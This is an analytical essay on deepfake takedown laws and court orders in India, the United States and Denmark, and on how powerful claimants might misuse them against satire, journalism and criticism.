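# Deepfake takedown rules and the suppression of criticism of powerful people

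## Removal systems for deepfakes and what counts as misusing them

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with software, that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which includes everything made or altered by AI or other software, much of it harmless. Over the past few years, courts, legislatures, governments and platforms have created fast ways to take deepfakes offline. Many of these also cover other unauthorised uses of a person's likeness, meaning the face, voice, name and manner by which others recognise them. The worry is that politicians, business leaders, religious figures and celebrities can use the same systems against accountability speech, meaning reporting, criticism, satire or disclosure about the conduct of someone with power.

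The need for takedowns is clearest with sexual images. In July 2025 a woman asked the Delhi High Court to stop eight social media accounts and nineteen pornographic websites from circulating explicit images of her, which her lawyer described as morphed photographs, deepfakes and nude pictures and videos. Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav viewed copies, called them "completely appalling", and ordered the accounts and websites to take the images down at once. He also ordered X and Meta to remove the links from their platforms, the government to block the websites, and the court's registry to delete the woman's name from the record. Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Porn Targeting Influencer* presents the case as one about deepfakes, but the injunction covered explicit images of her published without her consent, real or fabricated, so the judge did not need to decide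 which were genuine. The case for taking down a video of a politician accepting a bribe, by contrast, depends almost entirely on whether the video is genuine.

Many people are in her position. Researchers led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 7 percent said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The researchers counted threats as well as the making and sharing of images, so the figure is not a count of people who needed a post removed. Men reported the abuse more often than women (10.2 percent against 3.8 percent), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. In a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, 44 percent had seen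 sexualised AI imagery, and nearly one in five had made some or knew someone who had (*New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*).

Fraud is the other main reason to remove deepfakes quickly. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its 2025 figures, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers use cloned voices and believable videos of public figures, HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported. Such a video might show a famous investor appearing to recommend a fraudulent scheme. Scammers also use fake profiles and identity documents, so the total doesn't show how much money was lost to scams that used a real person's likeness. Complaints about people impersonating government officials rose from 17,367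 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), but this kind of fraud doesn't require AI.

Powerful people are among the real victims of deepfakes. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. Shultz found deepfake pornography, or some link to it, for 138 women and nine men, which is one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. The links included profile pages beside an app for generating nudes and search records for pages that no longer exist. A politician who asks a platform to remove one of these fakes has the same claim as the woman in Delhi, and the politician's power alone is not evidence of misuse.

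### Four routes to removal

The claimant is the person who wants material removed, and the uploader is the person who posted it. A claimant can go to a court, a government, or a platform. A request to a platform can be based on a statute or only on the platform's own rules.

In a lawsuit, a judge decides, and can do so quickly. The Delhi judge registered the woman's suit and granted the injunction on the same day, which was possible because the judge did not wait for the other side. Of thirty-one defendants, only Google and the Indian government had lawyers present. Against the rest, this was an ex parte interim injunction, a temporary order that a judge makes before trial without hearing the people it restrains. Lawyers call this a John Doe order, or in India an Ashok Kumar order, when the claimant cannot yet identify those people. The woman's suit listed the eight accounts by their handles,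 so the judge gave X and Meta fifteen days to disclose who ran them. The court would summon the account holders only after that, long after the images should have been removed.

The judge's order also covered links that nobody had found yet. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call a dynamic injunction, the woman could notify the platforms of new pages carrying the same images or identical content, and the platforms had to act without a fresh lawsuit. A platform that doubted whether a link belonged to the case could ask her to clarify, and she could then go back to the judge. An uploader who objects has to ask the court to change the order. This seems reasonable for copies of a fixed set of sexual images. It is less obviously reasonable when a celebrity sues in India over personality rights, a judge-made claim to control the uses of one's likeness, and the new links might be jokes or news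 reports.

Under a system called notice and takedown, a claimant can send a statutory notice to a platform without going to a judge, and the platform must remove the post within a deadline or risk a penalty. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers real and fabricated intimate images, gives platforms 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced that deadline since 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*. David Leibert, writing for the National Association of Attorneys General in August 2025, pointed out that the Act has no safeguards against false or malicious complaints but protects platforms from liability for removing lawful material. A platform that is unsure whether a post is lawful therefore has a strong incentive to remove it.

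American copyright law gives uploaders more protection. They can send a counter-notice, a formal reply that can lead to the material being restored unless the claimant sues. Platforms follow this process to keep their safe harbour, a conditional protection from liability for what users post. But the counter-notice comes after removal, and neither system gives uploaders a hearing while the post is still online.

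Under a government order, a ministry or regulator decides what platforms or internet providers must remove or block. Deadlines can be as short as a few hours, and the uploader may learn of the order only after the post has disappeared. Sometimes a judge orders the ministry to act. In July 2025 the Madras High Court gave India's IT ministry 48 hours to find, remove and block a woman lawyer's private videos, which her former partner had recorded without her consent, according to Singh's *Madras High Court directs MeitY to remove private videos of woman lawyer*. The ministry complied, but within a week the woman told the court that the videos had resurfaced on 39 websites, according to BOOM's *Madras HC Seeks MeitY Steps To Curb Spread Of Non-Consensual Images*. The court then urged the ministry to use hash-matching, in which software recognises copies of a known file and blocks new uploads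 of it. The case shows why victims want removal they can repeat without starting over. Officials can also act without a judge, as under India's 2026 IT Rules, and then nobody outside the government checks the facts first.

The most common route is probably the platform's own privacy or likeness form. The company decides under its own policy and largely at its own pace, and the uploader can contest the decision only if the company offers an appeal. In the Delhi case, Google's lawyer said the company had begun removing the links from its search results when it received the suit papers, and pointed the woman to public web forms for any others. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of fake, obscene content* reports a complaint to X by two Indian content creators about obscene fakes. Their lawyer told the court that X had not acted on it and relied on a policy permitting adult content.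 *Delhi HC Grants Sweeping Injunction Against AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (Ojha, 2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the judge ordered removal of the content, disclosure of the account holders and government-led blocking.

Claimants combine these routes. The July 2025 case involved an injunction, government blocking and Google's forms. An uploader whose post disappears may not know which route led to its removal, and so may not know where to complain.

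### Four things people call abuse

Over-removal is distinct from misuse. Over-removal is the removal of lawful material, whatever the claimant intended, and a tired moderator's mistake can be enough to cause it. Misuse is the use of a removal system against lawful accountability speech. An accusation that someone misused the system in bad faith needs separate proof.

Suppose someone posts a phone video of a minister accepting an envelope of cash, and the video is gone by the next morning. Critics will call the removal abuse, but they could mean several different things by that.

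The minister may have claimed that a genuine recording was a deepfake. Showing this requires a record of the minister's denial or removal request, along with good evidence that the video is authentic, such as the original file, a second recording of the same meeting, a competent forensic examination or, best of all, a later admission. A detection tool's score is not enough by itself, because these tools sometimes flag genuine videos as fake and miss fake ones. A false denial is not always a lie, since someone who sees ten seconds of a meeting from six years ago may not remember it.

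Alternatively, the video may be satire. Somebody used AI to show the minister stuffing banknotes into a hat, and the minister's office reported it as impersonation. Everyone agrees that the video is AI-generated, so forensic analysis won't settle the dispute. The question is whether a reasonable viewer would have taken it for real footage, and the evidence is the post itself, including its caption and setting, and the ground the office gave for removing it. The answer is often easy, particularly when a critic has only put the minister's photograph beside commentary. It is harder when a realistic parody loses its label as people repost it, because the claimant then has a reasonable objection to the unlabelled copy.

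A court order can also be too broad. The minister went to court over forty fake investment advertisements and had a good case, but the forty-first link on the list was the bribery video. Detecting this is tedious, because it requires getting the order and its list of links and checking what each link contained. The proportions matter, because one news report among forty scams is a very different finding from thirty news reports. The order's wording matters too. The Delhi suit complained of "objectionable and derogatory content", but the judge granted an injunction against non-consensual explicit images only. The wider phrase would cover most political criticism, so an order using it in a minister's suit could have reached nearly anything the minister disliked.

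The most serious charge is that someone sent a takedown notice they knew was false, for instance by claiming to own the copyright in a stranger's video. Evidence for this charge has to show that the sender knew, as a forged publication date, an invented identity, an internal message or a court's finding after hearing both sides could. An error in the notice is not enough. It also matters who sent the notice, because a minister's supporter or reputation-management firm may act without the minister's knowledge.

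One removal can fit more than one of these descriptions, but treating them as the same problem leads to bad remedies. Penalties for lying don't address an overbroad order that a claimant obtained honestly, and better forensic tests don't help a satirist who admits that the video is synthetic.

### Missing posts and unrecorded motives

All of the tests above require seeing the post, which outsiders usually can't do once a platform has taken it down. They have only the uploader's description, the claimant's description and perhaps a line in a court order. The Delhi judge was right to review the woman's material from a sealed envelope, since publishing the images so that people could check the decision would have harmed her again. But this leaves the public with only one sentence describing the material. If the claimant had been a politician and the material had been sealed in the same way,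 no reader of the order could have told whether the envelope held a nude fake or a bribery video.

Traces of removed material sometimes survive. More than a month after the authorities seized one prolific deepfake site, Shultz still found forty-seven records from it through Google. Such traces are bad for the people in the pictures and of little use to someone studying censorship, since a search listing may preserve a title and an address after the content itself is gone.

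A claimant's motive is even harder to establish. Claimants use removal forms to state what is wrong with a post, and one who minded the embarrassment more than the deception is unlikely to say so. Without a leak or a court finding, researchers have to infer motive from patterns, such as requests clustering before an election or a claimant reporting every hostile fake but none of the flattering ones. These patterns can suggest a motive, but they often have an innocent explanation too.

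The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. A newspaper with lawyers will protest publicly about a takedown, while someone with two hundred followers will probably give up. Some public complaints are false, because a scammer whose fake advertisement was removed can claim to be a critic. Confirmed cases therefore provide a minimum count of misuse but very little information about its rate. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many requests claimants made and what the targeted posts contained.

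## What the wording of takedown laws predicts

Removed posts are hard to study, but anyone can read the laws under which platforms remove them. The wording shows who can send a notice, what the sender has to promise, what a platform risks by refusing, and whether the uploader can object. These details help predict where misuse would be easy, but they don't prove that abuse occurs. People may send few false notices even when the law has no penalty for lying, or many when nobody enforces a heavy one.

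### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the law mainly created new crimes for publishing intimate images and new duties for platforms. CyberScoop reported that prosecutors could use the criminal part immediately, while platforms had a year to build a reporting system.

Most of the Act's protections for speech are in the criminal part. Publishing a real intimate image of an adult is a crime only if the adult had a reasonable expectation of privacy and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and if what it shows is "not a matter of public concern". The publisher must also have intended harm or caused it. Similar conditions apply to a fabricated image, which counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could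 not tell it from an authentic one. The U.S. Congress also exempted several kinds of good-faith disclosure, including those made to the police, in court filings, or to report "unsolicited or unwelcome conduct".

The takedown provision has none of these limits. It applies to any "intimate visual depiction" of the claimant published without their consent, whether the image is real or fake and whether or not it is newsworthy. Congress took the definition of that term from a 2022 statute, and it covers exposed genitals, some other nudity and sexually explicit conduct.

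Suppose a senator sends an explicit photograph of himself to an intern, and she posts it to show what he did. A prosecutor would have great difficulty charging her, because the senator's behavior is a matter of public concern and she was reporting unwelcome conduct. But he could ask the platform to remove the photograph, because it shows him and he did not agree to its publication. She could still describe it or post a censored copy, but she could not show the evidence itself there, which matters if he denies everything.

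Satire that includes nudity has the same problem. In July 2025 an episode of the American cartoon *South Park* ended with a realistic synthetic video of President Trump stripping naked in a desert. The makers were obviously mocking a politician, so the "public concern" condition would presumably protect them from prosecution. But a fan who uploads the clip to a social network has no equivalent protection against a takedown notice. This follows from the wording and does not mean that anyone sent a notice about the clip.

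The notice is short. It must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a way to contact the sender, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image "is not consensual", with any relevant information about the lack of consent. An authorised representative can send it. The sender does not have to swear an oath or prove their identity.

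A platform must remove an image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, after receiving a "valid removal request". Congress did not define "valid". A cautious platform could accept any notice that has the required elements, though one willing to take more risk could first check whether the image is intimate.

The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". This duty does not cover a news report showing a blurred frame of the image, since that is not an identical copy. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) encouraged platforms to go further by giving StopNCII, a service for adult victims, the codes used in hash-matching, so that other platforms can block the same image. This is very useful to someone whose pictures have spread to dozens of sites, but a platform that accepted a false notice could also pass its mistake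 on to others.

The Act applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post. According to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), this probably includes messaging and gaming services as well as social media. Congress excluded email, broadband providers and most sites that mainly publish material of their own choosing. The takedown rules therefore usually don't cover a newspaper's own website, but they do cover its posts on Facebook.

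### How copyright law differs

The natural comparison is section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act, section 3 | DMCA, section 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | None; the sender signs a statement of good-faith belief | Partial; the sender declares under penalty of perjury that they may act for the copyright owner, but needs only a good-faith belief that the post infringes |
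| Counter-notice | None | The uploader declares under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, gives a name and address, and accepts a federal court's jurisdiction |
| Restoration | No rule | The platform restores the post 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice, unless the claimant sues |
| Liability for false claims | None in the Act | Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation, in a notice or a counter-notice, owes damages and legal fees |

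The copyright rules are weaker than they look in a table. A politician who owns the copyright in a campaign video can truthfully swear to owning it and still be wrong that a critic's excerpt infringes it. The word "knowingly" also protects careless senders. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a 2015 case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying, before they send a notice. But it also held that an owner who honestly believes the use is unlawful escapes liability, even if mistaken. People still send false copyright notices despite the penalty.

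The DMCA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act also differ in how they protect a platform that removes a lawful post. Under the DMCA, a platform that acts on a notice keeps its protection against a claim by the uploader only if it promptly tells the uploader about the removal and handles any counter-notice properly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects good-faith removal without requiring the platform to do either.

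The DMCA protects a platform that removes material that someone claims is infringing *or* that looks infringing from the facts. Congress reused most of this wording for the new protection in 2025 but left out the "or". Read literally, the new protection applies only when the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that took down an obviously non-sexual bribery video might not qualify. I doubt this worries many platforms, since their terms of service usually let them remove whatever they like.

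### The platform's choice in numbers

Consider a platform that has received a notice and cannot tell whether it is valid. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Wrongly keeping an unlawful post costs the platform *L*, so keeping the post costs *pL* on average. A lawful post is worth *v* to the platform, so removal costs (1 − *p*)*v* on average. Removal is cheaper when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*v*, which rearranges to:

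*p* > *v* / (*v* + *L*)

The natural starting point for *L* is the penalty of $53,088 per violation that the FTC (2026) announced. If the post is worth one dollar, which is probably generous for an ordinary post, the threshold is 1/53,089, or about 0.002 percent. The platform should remove the post even if 9,999 out of 10,000 such notices are false.

No platform will pay $53,088 for every mistake. The FTC's warning letters describe that sum as a maximum. The Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", so one honest error in a decent system may not be a violation. The civil penalty provision cited in the letters also requires that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct broke the rule. The FTC must also learn of the failure and bring a case. To account for these limits, the penalty is multiplied by the chance that the platform ends up paying it.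 The table shows how likely a notice must be to be valid before removal becomes the cheaper choice.

| Chance of paying the full penalty | Post worth $1 | Post worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.002% | 0.19% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.19% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 95% |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the platform pays for only one in a thousand mistakes, it should still remove a post worth one dollar to it, even when only one notice in fifty is valid. But it should keep a post worth a hundred dollars unless the notice is quite likely to be valid. Weak enforcement therefore gives a lot of protection to posts that a platform values and much less to the rest.

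Bad publicity can raise either *L* or *v*. It raises *L* when a platform would face terrible publicity for leaving up a nude fake of a schoolgirl, whether or not the FTC acts. It raises *v* when a platform would be criticized for removing a newspaper's investigation. Suppose a public row with the newspaper costs $500 on top of the post's one-dollar value. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of the penalty, the threshold for removing the newspaper's post rises from 1.8 percent to 90 percent, while the threshold for an unknown user who posts the same material stays at 1.8 percent. If this is roughly how platforms behave, wrongful removals will fall mostly on people with small audiences.

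A powerful claimant changes the calculation more, because a politician may be just as angry when a platform refuses a false notice as when it refuses a valid one. If refusing would cost the platform more than $501 in legal and political trouble, it saves money by removing the newspaper's post, even when it knows the notice is false.

The formula leaves out the option of checking the post before deciding whether to remove it. On money alone, a check makes sense only if it costs less than the mistake it prevents, so it isn't worth spending two dollars of a moderator's time to avoid wrongly removing a one-dollar post. Software that detects nudity is far cheaper and would quickly show that a notice against a bribery video was false, but it would not help the intern, whose photograph really is explicit. So misuse of this particular law seems most likely against posts with some sexual content,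 and on services too small or careless to check.

### Trump's remark and the dispute over safeguards

In March 2025, before the House had voted on the bill, President Trump told a joint session of Congress that he looked forward to signing it. "I'm going to use that bill for myself too if you don't mind," he added, saying that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that opposed the bill, quoted the remark as confirmation of its fears.

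In his remark about the law, Trump complained of bad treatment, which is not a ground for removal under the Act, and did not mention sexual images. But he may have been joking, and the remark does not show that he or his staff ever sent a notice. He could also have a valid claim, like the European parliamentarians whose names Shultz found on deepfake pornography sites.

The EFF made three arguments against the bill that don't depend on Trump: nothing in it would deter someone from demanding the removal of lawful material, websites could not verify claims within 48 hours, and few websites would resist an elected official with the power to start an investigation. The last argument is the strongest, because a platform could face an investigation for refusing even a plainly bad notice.

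The EFF's main example is weaker. In early 2025 a fake video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet played on monitors at the US housing department, and people shared it online. The EFF accepted that most people would not call this an intimate image, but argued that the phrase "sexually explicit conduct" leaves room for interpretation. It leaves only a little room, because federal law defines the phrase with a list that includes real or simulated intercourse, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and lascivious exhibition of the genitals. A claimant would have to stretch "masochistic abuse" a long way to cover kissing someone's feet. A platform that asked a lawyer would probably keep the video, but few platforms will ask a lawyer about a post that is worth so little to them.

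The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, like the EFF, warns of over-removal, and adds that the lack of liability for fraudulent notices increases the risk.

Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that it covers only intimate images, which most criticism of politicians doesn't contain. If a minister used it against a bribery video, anyone who watched the video could see that the claim was false. This answers much of the worry about journalism, but the intern's photograph and the naked caricature still fall within the Act's wording, though such images are a small share of political speech.

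There is also a serious argument against a counter-notice. The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left it out deliberately to spare victims further harm from the complaint process. If the copyright rules applied to a woman whose former partner posted her pictures, she would send a notice and the platform would remove them. He could then send a counter-notice falsely claiming that she had consented, and the platform would put the pictures back unless she filed a federal lawsuit within about two weeks. Many women in her position would give up, because a lawsuit costs money and may put their names on the public record.

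That is a convincing reason not to copy section 512 wholesale. It is a weaker reason for having no penalty for knowingly false notices, because a penalty would not put any picture back online. But a vindictive former partner could use such a penalty to threaten a real victim with a lawsuit. The Regulatory Review expects bad-faith claimants to exploit the lack of a counter-notice, but gives no example of one who has.

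### The first months of enforcement

When enforcement began on 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It had sent letters to at least fifteen companies before the deadline, by Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's count. The FTC also reported warning twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, because they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law.

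In June the Justice Department also seized websites that had published forged nude images of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer alert of 23 September, explains how to complain about a platform that has missed the 48-hour deadline.

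Public reporting up to early December 2026 appears to contain no FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act, no total count of notices, and no documented false notice. The absence of lawsuits suggests that the chance of a penalty has so far been low, but platforms may well still remove posts to avoid one.

The absence of documented false notices is weaker evidence than it seems that such notices are rare. Congress did not require platforms to publish how many notices they receive or reject, or to tell uploaders why a post was removed, so the target of a false notice may never learn about it. The FTC describes its complaint website as a place to report platforms that ignored a valid request or have no process for making one. Neither category covers an uploader whose lawful post was removed. Complaints to the FTC will therefore reveal failures to remove posts long before they reveal excessive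 removals.

### Broader likeness laws in the United States and Denmark

The proposed NO FAKES Act would reach much further into political speech, because it covers digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance whether or not they are sexual. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the May 2026 version would make people and companies liable for distributing a replica that the person shown had not authorised, and platforms liable for hosting one they know is unauthorised.

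The bill has support from both parties but is not law. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee advanced it on 18 June 2026, and U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) records the committee's formal report to the Senate on 24 June. Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

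On paper, the NO FAKES Act protects critics better than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It excludes certain uses in news reporting, parody and criticism, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make it easier to suppress satire and commentary. The EFF, a digital-rights group, signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in that form.

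A platform has to apply the exclusions before any court does. Software can detect nudity fairly well, but deciding whether a realistic video of a minister stuffing banknotes into a hat is parody takes judgement, and sometimes depends on a caption that other users have cropped out. A law about replicas would not cover a genuine recording of the minister, but he could still claim that it was synthetic, and the platform might have no quick way to check.

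The sums are also larger. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a platform found liable would face at most $25,000 per work if it had followed the bill's procedures, and up to $750,000 if it had not. Those procedures include prompt removal after a valid notice, so a platform that keeps a post because it wrongly judges it to be parody may be risking the higher figure. Suppose a post is worth one dollar to the platform and one such mistake in a hundred costs it $750,000. Removing the post would then be cheaper than keeping it once the notice had a 1-in-7,500 chance of being valid. The people shown could sue the platform themselves, which makes the threat more credible when it comes from someone rich.

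Platforms would also have to use digital fingerprints to block repeat uploads of the same material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific that a mistaken match is effectively impossible. This should protect a news report that includes a few seconds of a fake, but it would not protect a fact-checker who reposts the identical file with a caption saying it is fake, because the fingerprint identifies only the file, not the caption.

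Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act gave uploaders no formal way to object. The sponsors added a counter-notice in 2026, modelled on the DMCA, after criticism from open-internet groups, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. An uploader could argue that the removal was a mistake, that the person shown had authorised the replica, or that an exclusion applied. The platform would send the objection to the claimant and, on Holland & Knight's reading, restore the post if the claimant did not sue within 14 days. If the final wording permits the platform to restore the post but does not require it, the platform would face the same incentives as before.

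A counter-notice would need a notarised physical signature, the Free Speech Coalition points out, whereas the DMCA accepts an electronic one. An anonymous satirist would have to visit a notary and then let the platform send the paperwork to the politician in the video. Anyone who knowingly files a false counter-notice would owe $25,000 or the actual damages plus fees, whichever is greater. The 2025 version of the bill also penalised knowingly false takedown notices. If that provision survives, both sides would risk a penalty for lying, but a wealthy claimant could afford it more easily than most uploaders.

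The Danish government published a draft amendment to its copyright law for consultation in the summer of 2025. The draft would give everyone a right to object when others share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. It exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of power or society, but the exemption does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests. The government planned for the rules to start on 31 March 2026, and any version in force may differ from the draft.

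The Danish exemption explicitly mentions criticism of power, which ought to help a satirist in court. A politician would probably invoke the exemption's limit, arguing that a realistic parody had misled voters and so endangered an important interest. A journalist who shows a fake to expose it would probably rely on the same exemption or on general protections for free expression.

The Danish proposal relies on existing rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act to deal with objections and false claims. Platforms must generally give the uploader reasons for a removal, and all but the smallest must offer an internal appeal. The uploader can appeal without swearing an oath or inviting a lawsuit, but the platform does not have to restore the post while it considers the appeal. The Act sets no fixed fine for sending a false notice. Instead, it requires platforms to stop processing notices,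 after a warning and for a period, from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. That would eventually stop a reputation-management firm that sends bad notices in bulk, but would do little about a politician who sends a single false notice in the week before an election.

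## Who sues in India over personality rights, and how the orders work

Indian judges developed personality rights case by case, and the country has no statute like the Danish proposal. The Delhi High Court developed much of the law on the commercial side of these rights in a dispute over singing dolls.

Daler Mehndi, a Punjabi pop star, had assigned the rights in his persona to his own company. The company sued four Delhi gift shops over dolls that resembled him and supposedly sang a few lines of his songs, and it won an ex parte restraining order in May 2002. One shopkeeper said he earned only 10 to 20 rupees on each doll and had lost interest in selling them, and the shops later stopped defending the case. Almost eight years after the first order, in *D.M. Entertainment Pvt. Ltd v. Baby Gift House And Ors* (2010), Justice S. Ravindra Bhat of the Delhi High Court granted a permanent injunction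 and 100,000 rupees in damages.

Bhat defined the right of publicity narrowly, as a right to stop others from appropriating one's identity for "unearned commercial gain". The public must be able to identify the claimant from the use, and a claimant who alleges a false endorsement must also prove that it probably misled consumers.

He then warned that too much emphasis on famous people's publicity rights could chill free speech, and said that caricature, lampooning and parody do not in themselves amount to commercial exploitation. A celebrity who felt defamed by a cartoon or a song could sue for libel damages. The case was about dolls and involved no parodist, so later judges could treat the passage as advice and not as a binding rule. He also left open the hard question of when parody becomes commercial exploitation. A satirist on YouTube may earn advertising money from every view, which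 lets a claimant call almost any popular joke commercial.

### The test that libel claimants face

Bhat's suggestion that offended celebrities sue for libel matters because libel claimants are supposed to find it much harder to get material removed before trial. The English Court of Appeal explained why in *Bonnard v. Perryman* in 1891. Publishing a damaging statement is wrongful only if the statement is untrue, so a judge can't tell whether the publisher has violated anyone's rights before determining whether the statement is true.

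The Supreme Court of India adopted that standard in *Bloomberg Television Production Services India Private Limited v. Zee Entertainment Enterprises Limited* (2024). A Delhi trial judge had ordered Bloomberg to take down an article about Zee, an Indian broadcaster, without hearing Bloomberg first, and the High Court had upheld the order. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside on 22 March 2024, three weeks after the trial judge's order.

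Before granting an interim injunction, a judge in India asks whether the claimant has a plausible case, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and whether money could repair the harm later. Chief Justice Chandrachud wrote that an injunction against journalism requires more. He said a judge should grant one ex parte only if the claimant establishes that the material is "malicious" or "palpably false" and the publisher's defence would undoubtedly fail at trial. He called the trial judge's order "unreasoned censorship" and warned that wealthy litigants can exploit slow trials, because an interim injunction is often a "death sentence" for the material. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the article was accurate, and Zee could apply again with Bloomberg present.

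These extra protections belong to defamation law. A minister who sues for defamation over the synthetic video of him stuffing banknotes into a hat has to deal with the possibility that he does take bribes. If he sues over his personality rights instead, he has to show only that the face is his and that he did not agree to its use, and the truth of the satirist's point is no defence. A judge who regards the claim as intellectual property can decide it on the three ordinary questions alone. The minister will probably do well on all of them, since his face is recognisable, an anonymous uploader isn't in court to describe any loss, and judges tend to accept that money cannot restore a reputation.

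Most claimants probably don't use the personality-rights label to avoid the defamation test. Asking whether a fake advertisement for diabetes medicine is palpably false would only waste time. A judge could also apply Bhat's parody exception, or the Supreme Court's concern for public debate, to a personality-rights claim, but judges rarely hear from anyone who would ask them to.

Claimants also combine the two kinds of claim. MBA Chai Wala, a tea company, sued nine YouTubers over disparaging videos to protect personality rights as well as its reputation in its trademark and business. According to a later order by the Delhi High Court (2024), the judge took the preliminary view in August 2023 that the videos were defamatory and told the YouTubers to take them down. Google was to remove the videos if the YouTubers had not done so within 72 hours. By November 2024 only one of the contesting defendants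 had appeared.

### A suit from filing to return date

The Delhi High Court's *Sudhir Chaudhary v. Meta Platforms Inc & Ors* (2025) sets out the standard procedure in unusual detail. Chaudhary is a television news anchor, and YouTube channels were using AI copies of him to present false news. He had a strong complaint. One channel, Deep News, had 364,000 subscribers and 825,000 views on one video, and his lawyers said it was making new videos daily.

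The lawyers sued thirteen channels and accounts, most identifiable only by username, and added a John Doe defendant to cover anyone else who did the same. They also named Meta, Google and two government departments, which were there to carry out the judge's orders. Claimants in commercial suits must normally try mediation first, but the judge, Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora, waived the requirement because the matter was urgent and the uploaders were unknown.

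None of the thirteen was present at the hearing on 10 October 2025. Meta and Google had lawyers present, but Arora described the companies as "not contesting parties" and did not summon them. Kaur argues in *Delhi HC's Orders in Sadhguru & Ankur Warikoo Cases* that platforms typically discuss how to comply and do not raise their users' rights, so defences such as satire and public interest never enter the record.

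Chaudhary's own oath was the main evidence that the videos were fake. Arora wrote that because Chaudhary had sworn to it, the court was "compelled to form an opinion" that the channels had used his image unlawfully. Relying on his oath is reasonable for a fake news bulletin, since an anchor knows which programmes he presented and has little reason to disown them. An oath would be much less reassuring if it came from a minister swearing that a bribery video was a deepfake.

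The complaint listed sixteen links. At the hearing, Chaudhary's lawyer asked to add others that his client had since found on the same channels. Arora extended the injunction to them that day and gave Chaudhary until 20 October to file them with a sworn statement. The second list had more than 190 entries, including some repeats. Every one may have been a false bulletin, but nobody at the hearing had any reason to check. Even the first list includes a clip that sounds like a joke. It came from an Instagram page with 726 followers, was captioned "Delhi tops in abusing" and asked viewers, in Hindi, who had sworn at them that day. Chaudhary's lawyers described it in the same words as the fake news.

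Arora gave the six uploaders with known email addresses 48 hours to remove their videos, after which YouTube had to remove any that were still up. The platforms had to remove the rest within 48 hours. Meta and Google also had three weeks to give Chaudhary the subscriber details of all thirteen uploaders and the IP addresses they had connected from. Disclosing these details is fair enough if the uploader is a scammer, but for an anonymous critic it may be worse than losing the post, because a judge can restore a video but can't undo a powerful person learning the critic's name.

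Like the woman in the July 2025 case, Chaudhary could send the platforms new links without a fresh lawsuit. Unlike hers, his order covered material "similar to the subject matter of the suit" as well as identical copies. The platforms had 48 hours to remove the material, or a day to raise doubts. Arora did not require anyone to tell the uploader about these later links. Someone whose account was not primarily a "rogue" one could ask Arora to modify the injunction, but only after promising not to infringe Chaudhary's rights.

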